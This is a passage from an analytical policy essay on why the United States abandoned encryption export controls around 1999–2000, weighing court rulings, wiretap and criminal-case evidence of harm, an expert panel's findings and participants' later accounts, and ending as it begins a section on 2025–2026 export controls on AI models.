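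The government therefore avoided a final decision on whether it could require export licences for source code, as it had when the transfer of encryption controls to the Commerce Department interrupted Karn's appeal. Neither rule change was necessarily a legal manoeuvre, since the transfer was also part of the bargain over key recovery. But in the summer of 1999 government lawyers had good reason to prefer a new rule to a rehearing, which might have set a stronger precedent against requiring licences for any kind of code.

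The court rulings explain at most a small part of what the administration gave up. The courts had protected a cryptographer's published source code, but the reversal also freed Microsoft and Netscape to sell finished products with long keys, which no judge had said the Constitution required. If fear of the courts had driven the policy, officials could have exempted published code, or added deadlines and court review to the licence, and kept the limits on everything else. Instead, they freed finished products first. The law firm WilmerHale, then called Hale and Dorr, told clients that autumn that the September announcement did not address source code or Bernstein's free-speech claims. The source code exemption came only with the final rule, after complaints about the draft.

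The court record was also less threatening to the controls in September 1999 than the May ruling suggests. Karn and Junger had lost, Patel's order against the rules was suspended, and the appeals court had upheld her decision by a single vote. By January 2000 the appeals opinion no longer had legal force, yet the administration went ahead with relaxing the controls. It is also unclear whether the lawsuits were independent of industry pressure. RSA Data Security, the National Association of Manufacturers and the Economic Strategy Institute, which had produced one of the large estimates of the controls' cost, all filed briefs in Bernstein's appeal.

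Regardless of how much officials later said the lawsuits worried them, the rulings most plausibly influenced the treatment of free source code, where they reinforced a demand others were already making. The limits on commercial products would probably have ended at about the same time without the rulings.

### How the danger enters the legal tests

Courts usually allow a prior restraint on national security grounds only if publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". This standard comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Ninth Circuit noted that the government did not claim encryption met this standard.

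The damage from publishing encryption code might have been large in total, but it was neither direct nor immediate. The NSA's main concern was the gradual spread of encryption around the world, which no single publication would cause. Even the harm from a single user depended on somebody building a working product, an intelligence target adopting it, and the NSA missing a message that would have mattered.

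In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a less competent article on the subject appeared elsewhere, and Diffie and Landau think it would almost certainly have lost if it had continued. The Ninth Circuit later cited the case when it described the national security exception. The order shows that a judge may accept a restraint when the feared harm is nuclear war, but the restraint became pointless once someone else had published.

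The harm matters differently under the more lenient *O'Brien* test. Richey and Gwin deferred to the President, so the government could nearly meet the test by asserting a serious danger. Martin, by contrast, wrote that officials had to show that the harms they named were "real, not merely conjectural", and that their rules would directly and materially reduce them. These two requirements correspond roughly to *H* and *s* in the inequality. A judge who followed Martin would have asked the Commerce Department for evidence on both the harm and the leaks, and its public reports had little on either.

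Export controls on a more dangerous technology would do better under both tests, but only if the government could prove the danger. A judge may still find a severe harm conjectural if it has not yet happened and depends on several uncertain steps. Leaks would also weaken the government's case under Martin's test, though less as the harm grows, because preventing even a small share of a catastrophe could count as a material benefit. The Ninth Circuit's objections had nothing to do with the size of the harm, so unless officials could show direct and immediate peril, they would still have needed clear criteria, a deadline for licensing decisions and judicial review.

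## Evidence of harm: criminal cases, wiretap counts and the 1996 expert panel

Chief Judge Martin wanted officials to prove the harms they named, and the Justice Department claimed it could. In June 1999 James Robinson, the head of its Criminal Division, told the Senate Commerce Committee that the department's concern was "not theoretical, nor is it exaggerated". He described a child pornography ring in several countries that had encrypted thousands of images, and a Northern Irish terrorist group that had encrypted files on targets such as police officers and politicians. British investigators read the terrorists' files after considerable effort, but in a computer hacking case encryption kept the government from learning the full extent of what the hacker had done.

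Robinson worried more about the future. He expected the threat to grow as encryption became stronger and standard in mass-market products, and Attorney General Janet Reno conceded that September that more criminals would use it. Police records from before and after the reversal can be used to check part of this forecast, but no comparable public record exists for the NSA.

### How the police got past encryption

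The fullest collection of cases came from Dorothy Denning, who supported key recovery, and William Baugh of the defence contractor SAIC. From late February 1997 they e-mailed a questionnaire to specialists in high-tech crime, and also questioned the FBI and police contacts in several countries. People remember the cases in which encryption caused trouble, so this method probably made the problem look more common than it was. Even so, they reported in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Denning and Baugh, 1997) that encryption had not stopped most of the investigations they heard about.

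*Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace* (Denning and Baugh, 1999) describes how investigators got into encrypted files. Japanese police found the key to the files of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that gassed the Tokyo subway in 1995, on a floppy disk. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Russia, had protected his files with ordinary commercial software and used his Russian code name as the password. A drug dealer in Dallas handed over his password, but he was out on bond and warned his associates, which made his address book less useful. In Bolivia, a company called AccessData took 12 of the 24 hours it was given to decrypt the files of terrorists who had killed four American marines.

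Successful decryption could be expensive or yield little. According to a book that Denning and Baugh cite, a government supercomputer took several months, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, to find the key to the hacker Kevin Poulsen's files. Dutch police decrypted a gangster's disk two years after seizing it and found little of interest, but he had already been convicted on other evidence.

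Encryption did defeat a few investigations. Campus police at one university gave up on a professor they suspected of trafficking in child pornography because they could not open his files. In a fraud that allegedly cost at least 300 victims more than $60 million, investigators broke two of the suspects' encryption systems but not the third. After an 11-year-old boy killed himself following a sexual assault, police near Denver could not read his electronic organiser, which might have named his attacker.

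Even when the police did recover encrypted data, the export limits helped them little. AccessData's Eric Thompson said that his firm recovered 80 to 85 per cent of the data protected by large-scale commercial software, and that in 90 per cent of the systems it broke, the weakness lay outside the encryption itself. If so, investigators usually got in because programmers or suspects had been careless, and a limit on key length made little difference. Denning and Baugh expected the success rate to fall as companies combined longer keys with better programming.

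Criminal cases involving encryption were few but increasing. Denning reported in 1997 that the FBI's computer forensics team at headquarters had found encryption in 2 per cent of 350 cases in 1994 (about 7) and in 5 to 6 per cent of 500 cases in 1996 (25 to 30). Later that year, Denning and Baugh estimated that there were 250 to 500 such cases a year across the United States, increasing by 50 to 100 per cent annually. But when the FBI began keeping proper records in April 1998, only 12 of its first 299 reports, or 4 per cent, mentioned encryption. Denning and Baugh suggested that the earlier estimate had been too high, that the first reports were unrepresentative, or that ordinary criminals were buying computers faster than they were learning to encrypt. Under any of these explanations, encryption was still rare in police work a few months before the controls fell.

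### Counting the wiretaps

Most of those cases involved computers that police had seized. A wiretap gives investigators fewer ways around encryption, because they must usually read the conversation without alerting the people having it. The FBI director testified in 1997 that the bureau could not help with five requests to decrypt intercepted communications in 1995 and 12 in 1996. Courts authorised about 1,150 criminal wiretaps in 1996. If all 12 requests came from those taps, encryption defeated about 1% of them.

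Nobody was collecting better figures. Denning and Baugh recommended recording what kind of encryption investigators met, whether they broke it, what it cost, and whether the investigation succeeded anyway. Congress adopted only a small part of this in 2000, when *106th Congress Public Law 197* required the yearly wiretap report to include the number of orders in which encryption appeared and whether it kept officials from getting readable text.

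In the first count, U.S. Courts, which publishes the wiretap reports, recorded 22 taps that met encryption among the 1,190 completed in 2000. Encryption blocked officials in none of them. This is hard to reconcile with the FBI's count of 12 failures four years earlier. The FBI may have included requests outside the courts' figures, such as those from classified investigations. The courts may also have missed some cases, because prosecutors sent no report for 23 of the taps that judges reported in 2000.

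The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, found that only 147 of the 32,539 wiretap orders from 2001 to 2014 involved encryption, or 0.45 per cent. Officials first reported a failure in the 2012 count, when U.S. Courts listed four taps they could not decipher. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) used the courts' figures to argue that the problem was shrinking. But state taps that met encryption rose from 57 in 2016 to 146 in 2018, according to U.S. Courts. U.S. Courts reported in 2020 that there were 343 such taps in 2019, and that officials failed to read 334 of them.

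| Year | Federal and state taps | Met encryption | Officials could not read | Share of all taps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,190 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | About 2,280 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

The design of telephones explains much of the delay. In the 1990s a device that encrypted calls well cost several hundred dollars, and both callers needed a compatible one. Digital mobile phones encrypted only the radio link to the nearest base station, so police with a court order could listen at the telephone company's switches. AT&T announced an encrypted telephone for the general market in 1992, and according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials developed the Clipper chip partly to prevent a mass market in such devices. Encryption from one phone to the other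 reached the mass market more than two decades later, when messaging services such as WhatsApp made it the default for every message. A telephone company that carries those messages has no readable copy to give the police.

The recent figures probably measure something real, but not how many criminals escaped. A tap that meets encrypted messages may still pick up ordinary calls. According to the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, arrests from taps rose 3 per cent that year although the number of taps fell 24 per cent. The number of taps had already fallen well below its 2015 level. Police may have stopped applying for taps they expected to be useless, in which case the count understates the harm, but the courts also attribute the latest drop to government shutdowns and to a backlog that the Drug Enforcement Administration cleared in 2024. The FBI could not supply the missing data either.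 The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) reported that Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, admitted that year that "we've done a really bad job collecting empirical data".

### What the NSA could not say in public

None of this evidence covers foreign intelligence. According to the published abstract of Denning and Baugh (1998), in *Encryption and Evolving Technologies*, they studied criminal investigations and not foreign intelligence operations. They had told the Senate that information about the NSA's work was classified but would have to be considered in any policy decision.

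The NSA's deputy director, Barbara McNamara, asked senators in June 1999 not to confuse the needs of national security with those of law enforcement. Her agency worked against many foreign targets at once, and she called its intelligence "perishable" because it was worthless if it reached a commander too late. Police could wait months for a supercomputer to decrypt Poulsen's files, but the NSA usually could not. It also had few of the other options that Denning and Baugh describe. Investigators had searched a suspect's home, offered him a plea bargain or taken a key from his disk, but an agency secretly listening to a foreign ministry can seldom do any of these. The success of the police in getting around encryption is therefore weak evidence that the NSA could do the same.

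McNamara predicted that freer exports would speed up the use of encryption by adversaries who had never bothered with it, and that crucial information could quickly become unavailable. In public she supported this mainly with an example from 1942, when Americans broke the Japanese naval code and learned of the plan to attack Midway Island. The example shows how valuable intercepted messages can be, but not how many were still readable in 1999 because of export controls. The loss to intelligence was probably the larger of the two harms, since most American interception was aimed at foreign countries, but outsiders cannot check its size.

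### The panel that saw secret evidence

One group of outsiders did get a closer look. During the dispute over the Clipper chip, Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. The council brought together 16 experts from government, industry and science, 13 of whom received security clearances. Kenneth Dam, deputy secretary of state under Reagan, chaired the panel. Diffie and Landau write that it included so many former officials that critics of the administration expected it to endorse the government's policy. In the summer of 1996, after 18 months, the panel rejected much of that policy.

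The panel concluded that "on balance, the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages". It weighed the two against each other without concluding that either was small, although people often cite this as a finding that strong encryption did little harm. Encryption also prevents crime by protecting companies from spies and bank customers from thieves. A panel that thought the loss to the NSA was serious could still have reached this conclusion if it thought the gain in security was greater.

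The panel wanted the government to relax export controls step by step but not to abolish them. It said products that met ordinary commercial needs should be easy to export, and in 1996 it included products with 56-bit DES in that group. For stronger products, it proposed quick approval for sales to trusted foreign companies that agreed to give officials decrypted data in response to a lawful request. It opposed any law against making or using encryption in the United States, thought key escrow too untested for the government to promote aggressively, and wanted more money spent on helping the police adapt.

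The panel saw the controls as a means of delay. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read less foreign traffic, but they hoped to slow the change. The controls also let the government see what companies were building, since anyone who wanted to export had to ask permission. The hope of delay may be why the panel recommended keeping some of the controls even though they were leaky.

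The panel members with security clearances concluded that people could debate encryption policy sensibly without classified material. They thought secrets mattered in particular operations but not to the general direction of policy. Their judgement is the best evidence that the classified part of the NSA's case would not have changed the outcome, because they had seen some of it and had no obvious reason to play it down. But readers without clearances still have to trust them. The judgement also concerned the broad policy in 1996, so it cannot show how much intelligence the country lost after 2000.

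The government ignored the panel at first, but by the end of 1998 the export rules closely resembled the panel's proposals. The January 2000 rule went further, allowing the export of encryption with long keys to ordinary buyers without requiring any promise of access to their data. The panel's view of the harm could therefore explain the 1998 concessions better than the later reversal. By 1999, however, the panel's standard could have justified looser rules than those of 1998, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation had since broken DES and 56-bit keys no longer met ordinary commercial needs.

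### Whether the focus on crime weakened the policy

The administration publicly defended the controls as a way to fight crime, although they existed mainly for intelligence. Diffie and Landau argue that this justification forced officials to design proposals that met the needs of the police. The proposals moved away from the broad, invisible interception that the NSA wanted and towards individual surveillance under a court order, which might require help from a foreign court. The intelligence agencies saw that they were getting less out of the policy, and they defended it less vocally.

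The history of key escrow fits this account. Under the Clipper plan, American agencies would have held the keys even to chips sold abroad, but later plans allowed private and, in principle, foreign key holders. To get a key from a firm in Germany, the NSA might have had to tell a German court whom it was watching, which would often have defeated the purpose of the surveillance. The police would have gained much more from such a system than the NSA would.

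McNamara's testimony seems to count against Diffie and Landau, because in June 1999 she was still telling senators that the PROTECT Act, the Senate bill to loosen the controls, would make the NSA's work "difficult, if not impossible". But many of her objections concerned the review and reporting duties, which the January 2000 rule largely kept. Diffie and Landau write in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the NSA approved that rule and the further relaxation of July 2000, although everyone could foresee that they would make some traffic unreadable.

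The NSA may have decided that it could accept the loss of limits on key length if it kept the review, the reports and the licences for foreign governments. Or the White House may have overruled it and left it to negotiate the details. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, cite no internal document showing that the agencies had lost interest. Their explanation is plausible, but approval after the decision is weak evidence of what the NSA wanted before it.

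### Modest harm or late harm

The public record on policing supports two readings, and on one of them the harm was modest. For fifteen years after the government gave up the controls, encryption hardly ever defeated a wiretap, and investigators usually found another way into computers they had seized. Encryption also seldom hides who is talking to whom, even when the messages stay unreadable. Denning and Baugh describe a terrorist group whose encrypted messages the authorities could not read at the time. The authorities could still map the group's contacts, and they later found the key on a seized hard disk. Diffie and Landau think mapping contacts was more useful against terrorists than listening to what they said.

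Stewart Baker, the former NSA lawyer, argues that the harm was real but delayed. The wiretap counts since 2016 are the best support for his view. They also bear out Denning and Baugh's 1997 forecast that the effect on the police would depend on the encryption that companies built into their main products, because many criminals would use whatever came with those products.

A harm that arrives late can be as worth preventing as one that arrives early. Suppose the harm starts at 1 unit in the first year and grows by 1 unit a year, adding up to 55 over ten years. A control that delays this by three years leaves 28 units in the decade and prevents 27, or nearly half. In the earlier example, where the harm was the same every year, the same delay prevented only three-tenths. But most of the harm prevented falls in later years, while exporters and customers pay for the control from the start. An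 administration facing an election in 2000 had little reason to accept that trade-off.

Baker's reading faces a harder question, whether the controls could have delayed the change that mattered. WhatsApp and Apple are American companies, so a limit on key length still in force in the 2010s would have bound them. But it would also have left their customers with keys that a hobbyist could break, and by then people could have chosen foreign services. The wiretap figures show that encryption eventually hurt the police, but not how much of that harm the 1990s rules would have prevented.

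The delayed harm is also evidence against the idea that officials gave up the controls because they thought strong encryption was harmless. Robinson and Reno expected criminals to use it more, but in 1999 they had too few documented cases to resist pressure from Congress and the software industry.

### After 11 September 2001

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 were a rough test of how much perceived danger affected encryption policy. Public alarm rose sharply, and within days Senator Judd Gregg of New Hampshire called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he quietly gave up after several weeks.

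Diffie and Landau explain the failure by noting that the attacks had not changed the conditions that led to the reversal, such as the needs of business and the spread of open-source software. They add that the intelligence agencies already knew about the terrorist threat when they accepted the new rules in 2000, so the attacks gave officials no reason to reconsider.

This is some evidence that greater fear would not have been enough to bring the controls back, but weaker evidence about whether it could have saved them in 1999. Investigators found no sign that encryption had contributed to the failure to prevent the attacks, so people were more afraid of terrorism without much more reason to fear encryption. Gregg also didn't want a return to the old export limits. He wanted encryption makers to give officials access, an idea industry had already defeated once. And even if the limits had been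 worth keeping in 1999, they were harder to restore in 2001, after American companies had sold strong products abroad for more than a year and a half.

The alarm did lead to other laws, including the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001 and which expanded the government's surveillance powers. Many of those powers relied on American telephone companies and internet providers, which had to obey court orders. But a new limit on encryption would have had to work on programs that people in other countries had already installed.

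## What the participants said, in 1999 and later

The officials who dropped the controls gave their reasons on the day of the announcement, and a few people who had worked on the policy gave theirs more than twenty years later. They disagree about how much the software companies influenced the decision.

### The briefing of 16 September 1999

John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, departed from his prepared speech to respond to a wire story he had just been handed, which claimed that the White House had sacrificed national security and law enforcement to please the high-tech industry. He called this "completely wrong", according to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999). He said that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies strongly supported the new strategy, and that they had written the first draft and taken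 it to the other agencies. The main reason he gave was that the military itself needed strong encryption, because no organisation had a larger presence on computer networks and it was as vulnerable there as anyone else.

When a reporter asked whether the market and corporate pressure were behind the change, Hamre said no and blamed the complexity of the old rules. They had varied by country, trading partner, industry and key length, which he said led to mistakes and security risks. He had a point, since under the 1998 exceptions a hospital in an approved country could buy products that a drug maker in the same country could not. But a wish for simple rules does not explain why the rules became looser, because a single 56-bit limit for every buyer would also have been simple.

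Attorney General Janet Reno accepted that the policy would lead more terrorists and criminals to use encryption. When asked how she could support it after long opposing it, she pointed to talks with industry that had begun about a year earlier. The companies had sympathised with the police and suggested the FBI technical centre that the administration now wanted Congress to fund. She admitted that the accompanying bill gave the police no new power to obtain evidence, and said she hoped their existing powers would be enough.

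Reno and Hamre both denied that they were relaxing the controls. Yet Reno said in her opening statement that the announcement "substantially relaxes export controls", and Commerce Secretary William Daley called it a liberalization. Reno and Hamre needed the support of members of Congress who wanted strict controls. Hamre had already spoken to the chairmen of the House Armed Services and Intelligence committees, which had voted in July for more presidential power over exports, and he was asking for help in stopping the SAFE bill. Some of these allies felt betrayed. Reason reports that on 28 September Representative Curt Weldon, a long-time supporter of the controls, angrily asked officials how they could adopt this policy after so many warnings. Hamre's denial that companies had forced the change is weak evidence, since admitting it would have confirmed the story he was trying to rebut.

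Hamre's claim about the first draft is more specific, and other officials in the room could have contradicted it. If it is true, the White House did not simply overrule the Defense Department. But an agency that expects to lose may prefer to write the terms itself. Hamre said he had objected to the bills in Congress because they removed the technical review and the reports on exports, and his department's strategy kept both. When a reporter asked why the licence requirement for sales to foreign governments had survived, Daley mentioned foreign policy, and Hamre added, "Because we insisted on it."

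The written strategy released that day gave reasons closer to the industry's. Cohen, Reno and colleagues (1999), in *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century*, told the President that it had become harder to balance security and commerce by limiting exports. They cited the need for encryption in electronic commerce, more sophisticated foreign products, a growing number of software vendors and new ways of distributing software. They did not call the controls futile, but they wrote that technology was advancing so fast that the government had to keep reconsidering its attempts to control the spread of that technology. Cohen, the first signatory, was the defense secretary and Hamre's superior.

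Nobody at the briefing said that strong encryption was harmless, although saying so would have helped justify loosening the rules. However, Reno had a reason to stress the danger, since she was asking Congress for money to deal with it.

### Explanations from the press

The next day's *New York Times* called the change a reversal and reported that the White House had acted against pressure from the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Kehl and colleagues, who quote the article, do not mention Hamre's claim that the intelligence agencies helped write the strategy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the agencies resisted at first and then negotiated.

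McCullagh, writing for *Wired News* the same day, doubted that the pending House vote or Vice President Gore's candidacy could fully explain the change. At the briefing, Reno remembered about two meetings with Gore on the subject and referred further questions to his office. Her answer shows that he took part, but not that he decided anything. McCullagh thought the bill the White House was sending to Congress might better explain the change. It would have let prosecutors use decrypted evidence without revealing how they had obtained it, so he suspected that the agencies expected to read encrypted messages by other means.

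A few months later, Reason collected views from both sides of the dispute. Dorothy Denning, who had supported key escrow, said that officials had begun to see that it was futile to force the whole market into something like the Clipper chip, and that the police were learning to handle encrypted evidence. Stewart Baker, the former NSA lawyer, thought the controls had largely served their purpose. Without them, he argued, companies would almost certainly have built encryption into the operating system of every mass-market computer, and the delay had given the intelligence agencies time to adapt. Jerry Berman, whose Center for Democracy and Technology had opposed the controls, said the government had realised that delay could no longer be its policy.

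Baker and Berman described a policy that had worked for some years and then reached its limit. Baker had helped run it and had an interest in calling it a success, but Berman had no such interest.

### Eleven interviews

Jarvis and Martin later asked why the key-escrow policy had failed. They approached 55 people, including former cabinet officials, intelligence directors, company heads and campaigners. Eleven agreed to talk, and Craig Jarvis asked them all the same questions in video interviews between January and March 2021. Jarvis and Martin concluded that the decisive cause was industry's argument that foreigners would not buy products whose keys the American government could get. They found that the spread of cryptographic knowledge, the court rulings and the deadlock in Congress mattered much less.

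| Person | Role in the 1990s | What the person said about the causes |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce McConnell | Co-chair of the administration's encryption committee | Industry was "the biggest factor" |
| Dorothy Denning | Computer scientist who advised the FBI | Industry had perhaps the largest role |
| William Reinsch | Commerce official in charge of export controls | No single cause, but fierce industry resistance was important |
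| Stewart Baker | NSA general counsel until 1994 | Industry and privacy groups together |
| Jim Bidzos | Head of RSA Data Security | The lobbyists made the difference |
| Jim Dempsey | Center for Democracy and Technology | Industry's claim about foreign buyers, and foreign governments' refusal to endorse key escrow |
| Marc Rotenberg | Electronic Privacy Information Center | Court rulings, foreign governments and the National Research Council report were all influential |
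| Mitch Kapor | Co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation | Encryption was going to spread, and insiders saw that they could not win |
| Douglas Miller | Lobbyist for the Software Publishers Association | Strong foreign programs left the controls with no security benefit |
| Bruce Schneier | Cryptographer and critic of the policy | The court rulings had no direct effect |
| Richard George | Technical director on the NSA's defensive side | Court rulings and public anger about privacy |

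Jarvis and Martin correctly count George as the only person who doubted industry's influence, but few of the others clearly put industry first. McConnell and Denning did, and Bidzos came close. Kapor said the controls were dropped because they had become futile. In the remarks Jarvis and Martin publish, Rotenberg gave weight to several causes without ranking them.

In the interviews, McConnell called the free program PGP "background noise" in the policy discussions, because officials doubted that a program without a company behind it would gain many customers. Denning thought it had no effect at all. Baker recalled that the NSA knew criminals and terrorists could write their own encryption. He thought the agency would gladly have accepted a guarantee that no company earning more than $10 million a year would write any, because it expected smaller developers to make mistakes that it could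 exploit. This matches what the NSA's deputy director told the Senate in 1999 about individual terrorists and "ubiquitous" encryption. Critics most often cited the controls' failure to stop determined users, but that failure seems to have troubled officials little.

The study's categories obscure the role of foreign commercial products, because they count the failure to bind foreign suppliers as industry's argument. That is partly why industry ranks first. McConnell said that by late 1997 the general feeling in government was that the horses were "out of the barn", and that officials wondered why they were holding back American industry. He credited the companies with persuading them that foreigners would buy encryption elsewhere, which would hurt American firms and leave the government knowing less about what people used. Reinsch recalled that encryption products were not hard to make. If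 foreigners were going to buy one anyway, he thought it better that they buy an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one that officials knew nothing about.

Bidzos said that at a fundraising event in late 1997, President Clinton told him he had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI were all urging caution. Bidzos thought Clinton understood both that encryption would inevitably spread and that the controls could slow a technology-driven economic boom. No other witness confirms the conversation, and Bidzos had spent years lobbying against the controls.

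McConnell gives the strongest evidence on the courts. He said the documents his committee sent to senior officials and the President never treated the cases of Karn, Bernstein and Junger as material to key escrow, although the Justice Department had reviewed all of them. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the department may have kept quiet to protect a policy it favoured, or thought the cases posed little threat.

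George, by contrast, called the rulings the "main driver" of the policy's end, though he thought the underlying problem was that much of the country objected to key escrow on privacy grounds. Jarvis and Martin question whether he could see the companies' lobbying from his job protecting the government's own communications. In that job he would also have seen little of how the White House reacted to court rulings.

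The study's treatment of Congress is its weakest part. Jarvis and Martin give Congress a minor role partly because the interviewees said little about it. But the interview questions specifically covered industry, private cryptographers and the lawsuits, and none covered Congress or foreign governments. Interviewees could still raise either subject, and Dempsey and Rotenberg did bring up the cryptography guidelines that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development issued in 1997. McConnell said industry had been very effective at building support in Congress, which suggests that working through Congress was one of the main ways companies put pressure on the administration.

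Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that secrecy laws limited what former officials could say, and that people on both sides may have defended their own records. They also note that Bidzos had an incomplete memory of the companies' key-recovery alliance. No FBI official took part, and neither did Hamre, Reno, Gore or anyone who had led the NSA.

Jarvis and Martin place the end of key escrow in about late 1997, nearly two years before the liberalization, although Gore did not drop the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products until September 1998. The breaking of DES, the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Bernstein and the progress of the 1999 SAFE bill all came after late 1997. The interviews therefore cannot show how much those events mattered for the export controls.

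The two policies also failed in different ways. Reinsch said everyone understood that key escrow would not work if companies did not want to build it. Industry could therefore defeat it by refusing to cooperate. The export limits on key length only required companies to obey, which they did until the end, so industry had to change the government's mind to get the limits lifted.

Still, two of the interviewees, Reinsch and McConnell, worked on the 1999 decision. Reinsch answered questions at the September briefing, where Steinberg thanked McConnell as one of two staff members who had "really made this all possible". Both interviewees later emphasized industry, which is a reason to distrust Hamre's denial, even though they were talking about key escrow.

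### Historians and the military as a customer

Diffie and Landau put less weight on lobbying than on the spread of open-source software and the demand for encryption that the internet created. They also cite the American military's wish to save money by buying ordinary commercial software and hardware, a cause that hardly appears in the interviews.

Most firms built to the export standard even for American customers, so the military had to accept weak encryption or pay for custom systems. Diffie and Landau think it could no longer afford custom systems on the scale it needed, so the only way to get strong encryption into commercial products at home was to let companies export it.

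The government's figures support them on the military's needs. Cohen and colleagues wrote that the Defense Department had run mostly its own systems over government-owned circuits twenty years earlier. By 1999 it had 2.1 million computers on more than 10,000 networks, and 95 per cent of its communications used public circuits or commercial products. Hamre's reasons for drafting the strategy also fit this account. The NSA was part of his department, so the same officials were responsible for the interception that the controls protected and for the networks that weak products exposed.

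But the military had depended on commercial products for years while the department defended the controls. The department preferred key escrow, which would have protected its own networks without giving up access to other people's messages, but that option was gone by 1999. It could also pay for better protection, and had set aside more than $500 million for a security system that would use a range of encryption products, with stronger ones for more secret work. Military demand probably explains why the department drafted the change instead of fighting it. That demand raised *C*, the cost of the controls, but there is little sign that it would have ended them without pressure from companies and Congress.

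In 2003, Vandana Pednekar-Magal and Peter Shields attributed the failure of key escrow mainly to the conflict between the White House and Congress. Jarvis and Martin quote their conclusion that Congress would have ended the Clipper chip by passing the SAFE bill if the administration had not withdrawn the chip. If this refers to the chip itself, the dates don't fit, because the chip had found few buyers by the time Representative Goodlatte first introduced the bill in 1996. The conclusion is also doubtful for the later key-recovery plans, because the House was still divided over the bill in 1997. It fits September 1999 better, when most members had signed on to the bill, though its passage was still uncertain. Pednekar-Magal and Shields also suggested that Congress might have accepted Clipper if other governments had supported it. If so, foreign resistance made the domestic opposition hard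 to overcome.

Kehl and colleagues argue that the decisive factor was a broad coalition of companies, privacy groups and technical experts, supported by growing estimates of lost sales and evidence of foreign products. They were writing in 2015 to persuade readers that governments should not demand access to encrypted phones, and an account in which organised opposition defeats such demands suited that purpose. They do not try to separate the causes. They also report that the announcement surprised many of the campaigners, which suggests that the final decision resulted partly from bargaining inside the government that the coalition could not see.

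In August 1999 the subcommittee on encryption that advised the President recommended raising the limit for mass-market products to 128 bits. It argued, among other things, that such products were hard to control once firms could export them "even to limited sectors". On this view, the concessions to banks, insurers and hospitals had made the remaining limits harder to enforce, because copies sold to favoured buyers could reach everyone else. Hamre's complaint about complicated rules points to a similar problem, but neither he nor the subcommittee gave examples of such leaks. When a reporter asked at the briefing whether the administration had considered the recommendations, Daley answered that there would be a meeting the following week.

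*Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) looks at a longer period and attributes the failure of successive American rules to public opinion and new technology. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the export rules to publications was unconstitutional, yet officials kept the rules for almost two decades. Legal doubt alone had not made them give up the rules, so the court rulings of the 1990s would have had to worry officials in some new way to change their minds.

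### Whether the agencies expected other ways in

A final explanation is that the agencies gave up the limits on key length because they expected to get the information by other means. McCullagh described two ways this could happen the day after the briefing. In the first, the NSA would look for flaws in commercial programs, which were full of them, and the proposed secrecy rule would keep its methods from being disclosed in court. In the second, officials would use their power over exports to press companies to build weaknesses into their products. A former NSA analyst told him the second was likely. McCullagh cited as a precedent a 1995 *Baltimore Sun* report that the NSA had for decades rigged the machines of Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer. The company disputed the claim.

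Hamre's remarks support the first version. He said the new policy would require a "significant" research programme and new tools, and that he could not discuss parts of the budget. When a reporter asked why officials cared where a product went after it left the country, Hamre replied that they needed to understand the technical environment to develop those tools. He also complained that companies seeking approval too often sent marketing material instead of technical information.

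The second version fits the new rules badly. Officials who planned to trade export approval for hidden weaknesses would have given up most of their bargaining power, because they could no longer delay an ordinary sale for months.

Later disclosures show that the NSA did pursue other methods. Jarvis and Martin summarise documents, leaked in 2013 by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that describe a large effort to get around encryption. It included influencing technical standards, using powerful computers and working with technology companies. According to a British document from 2010, the NSA had led this effort for the past decade, which puts its start close to the time of the liberalization. Another programme, which collected data held by American internet companies, began only in 2007, so officials could not have been counting on it in 1999.

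The timing fits two explanations. The agencies may have agreed to the change because they already had other methods, or they may have developed those methods because they had lost the public argument. Jarvis and Martin think the second is possible, and Foley also describes the NSA as turning from public lobbying to secret techniques. Hamre's words slightly support the second explanation. He spoke of tools that his department still had to develop, and said it would have had to do that work anyway. Reno, asked whether the government could read a terrorist's message protected by a key longer than 64 bits, said only that officials had looked carefully and thought they could get the evidence.

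If the agencies were counting on other methods, they expected less harm from free exports than their testimony to Congress implied, at least for targets important enough to justify the expense. Finding a flaw in one product or breaking into one computer does not restore the ability to sort through large volumes of unencrypted traffic, which the NSA had said it most feared losing. Other methods could therefore have made the loss easier to accept, but the requests for money suggest that the agencies still expected it to do significant harm.

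## Attempts to control AI models in 2025 and 2026

The United States has applied export controls to AI models twice. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of some advanced models, but the government never enforced it. A June 2026 order cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models and lasted 18 days. Both episodes were too short to show how much such controls would leak over several years, but they show that the problem encryption controls faced applies fully to some AI models and only partly to others, depending on how a developer releases them.

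A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, while developers of hosted models keep them on their own servers or a cloud company's, and users only send requests and receive answers. Encryption programs in the 1990s resembled open-weight models in that every user received a working copy.

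### The weights rule of January 2025

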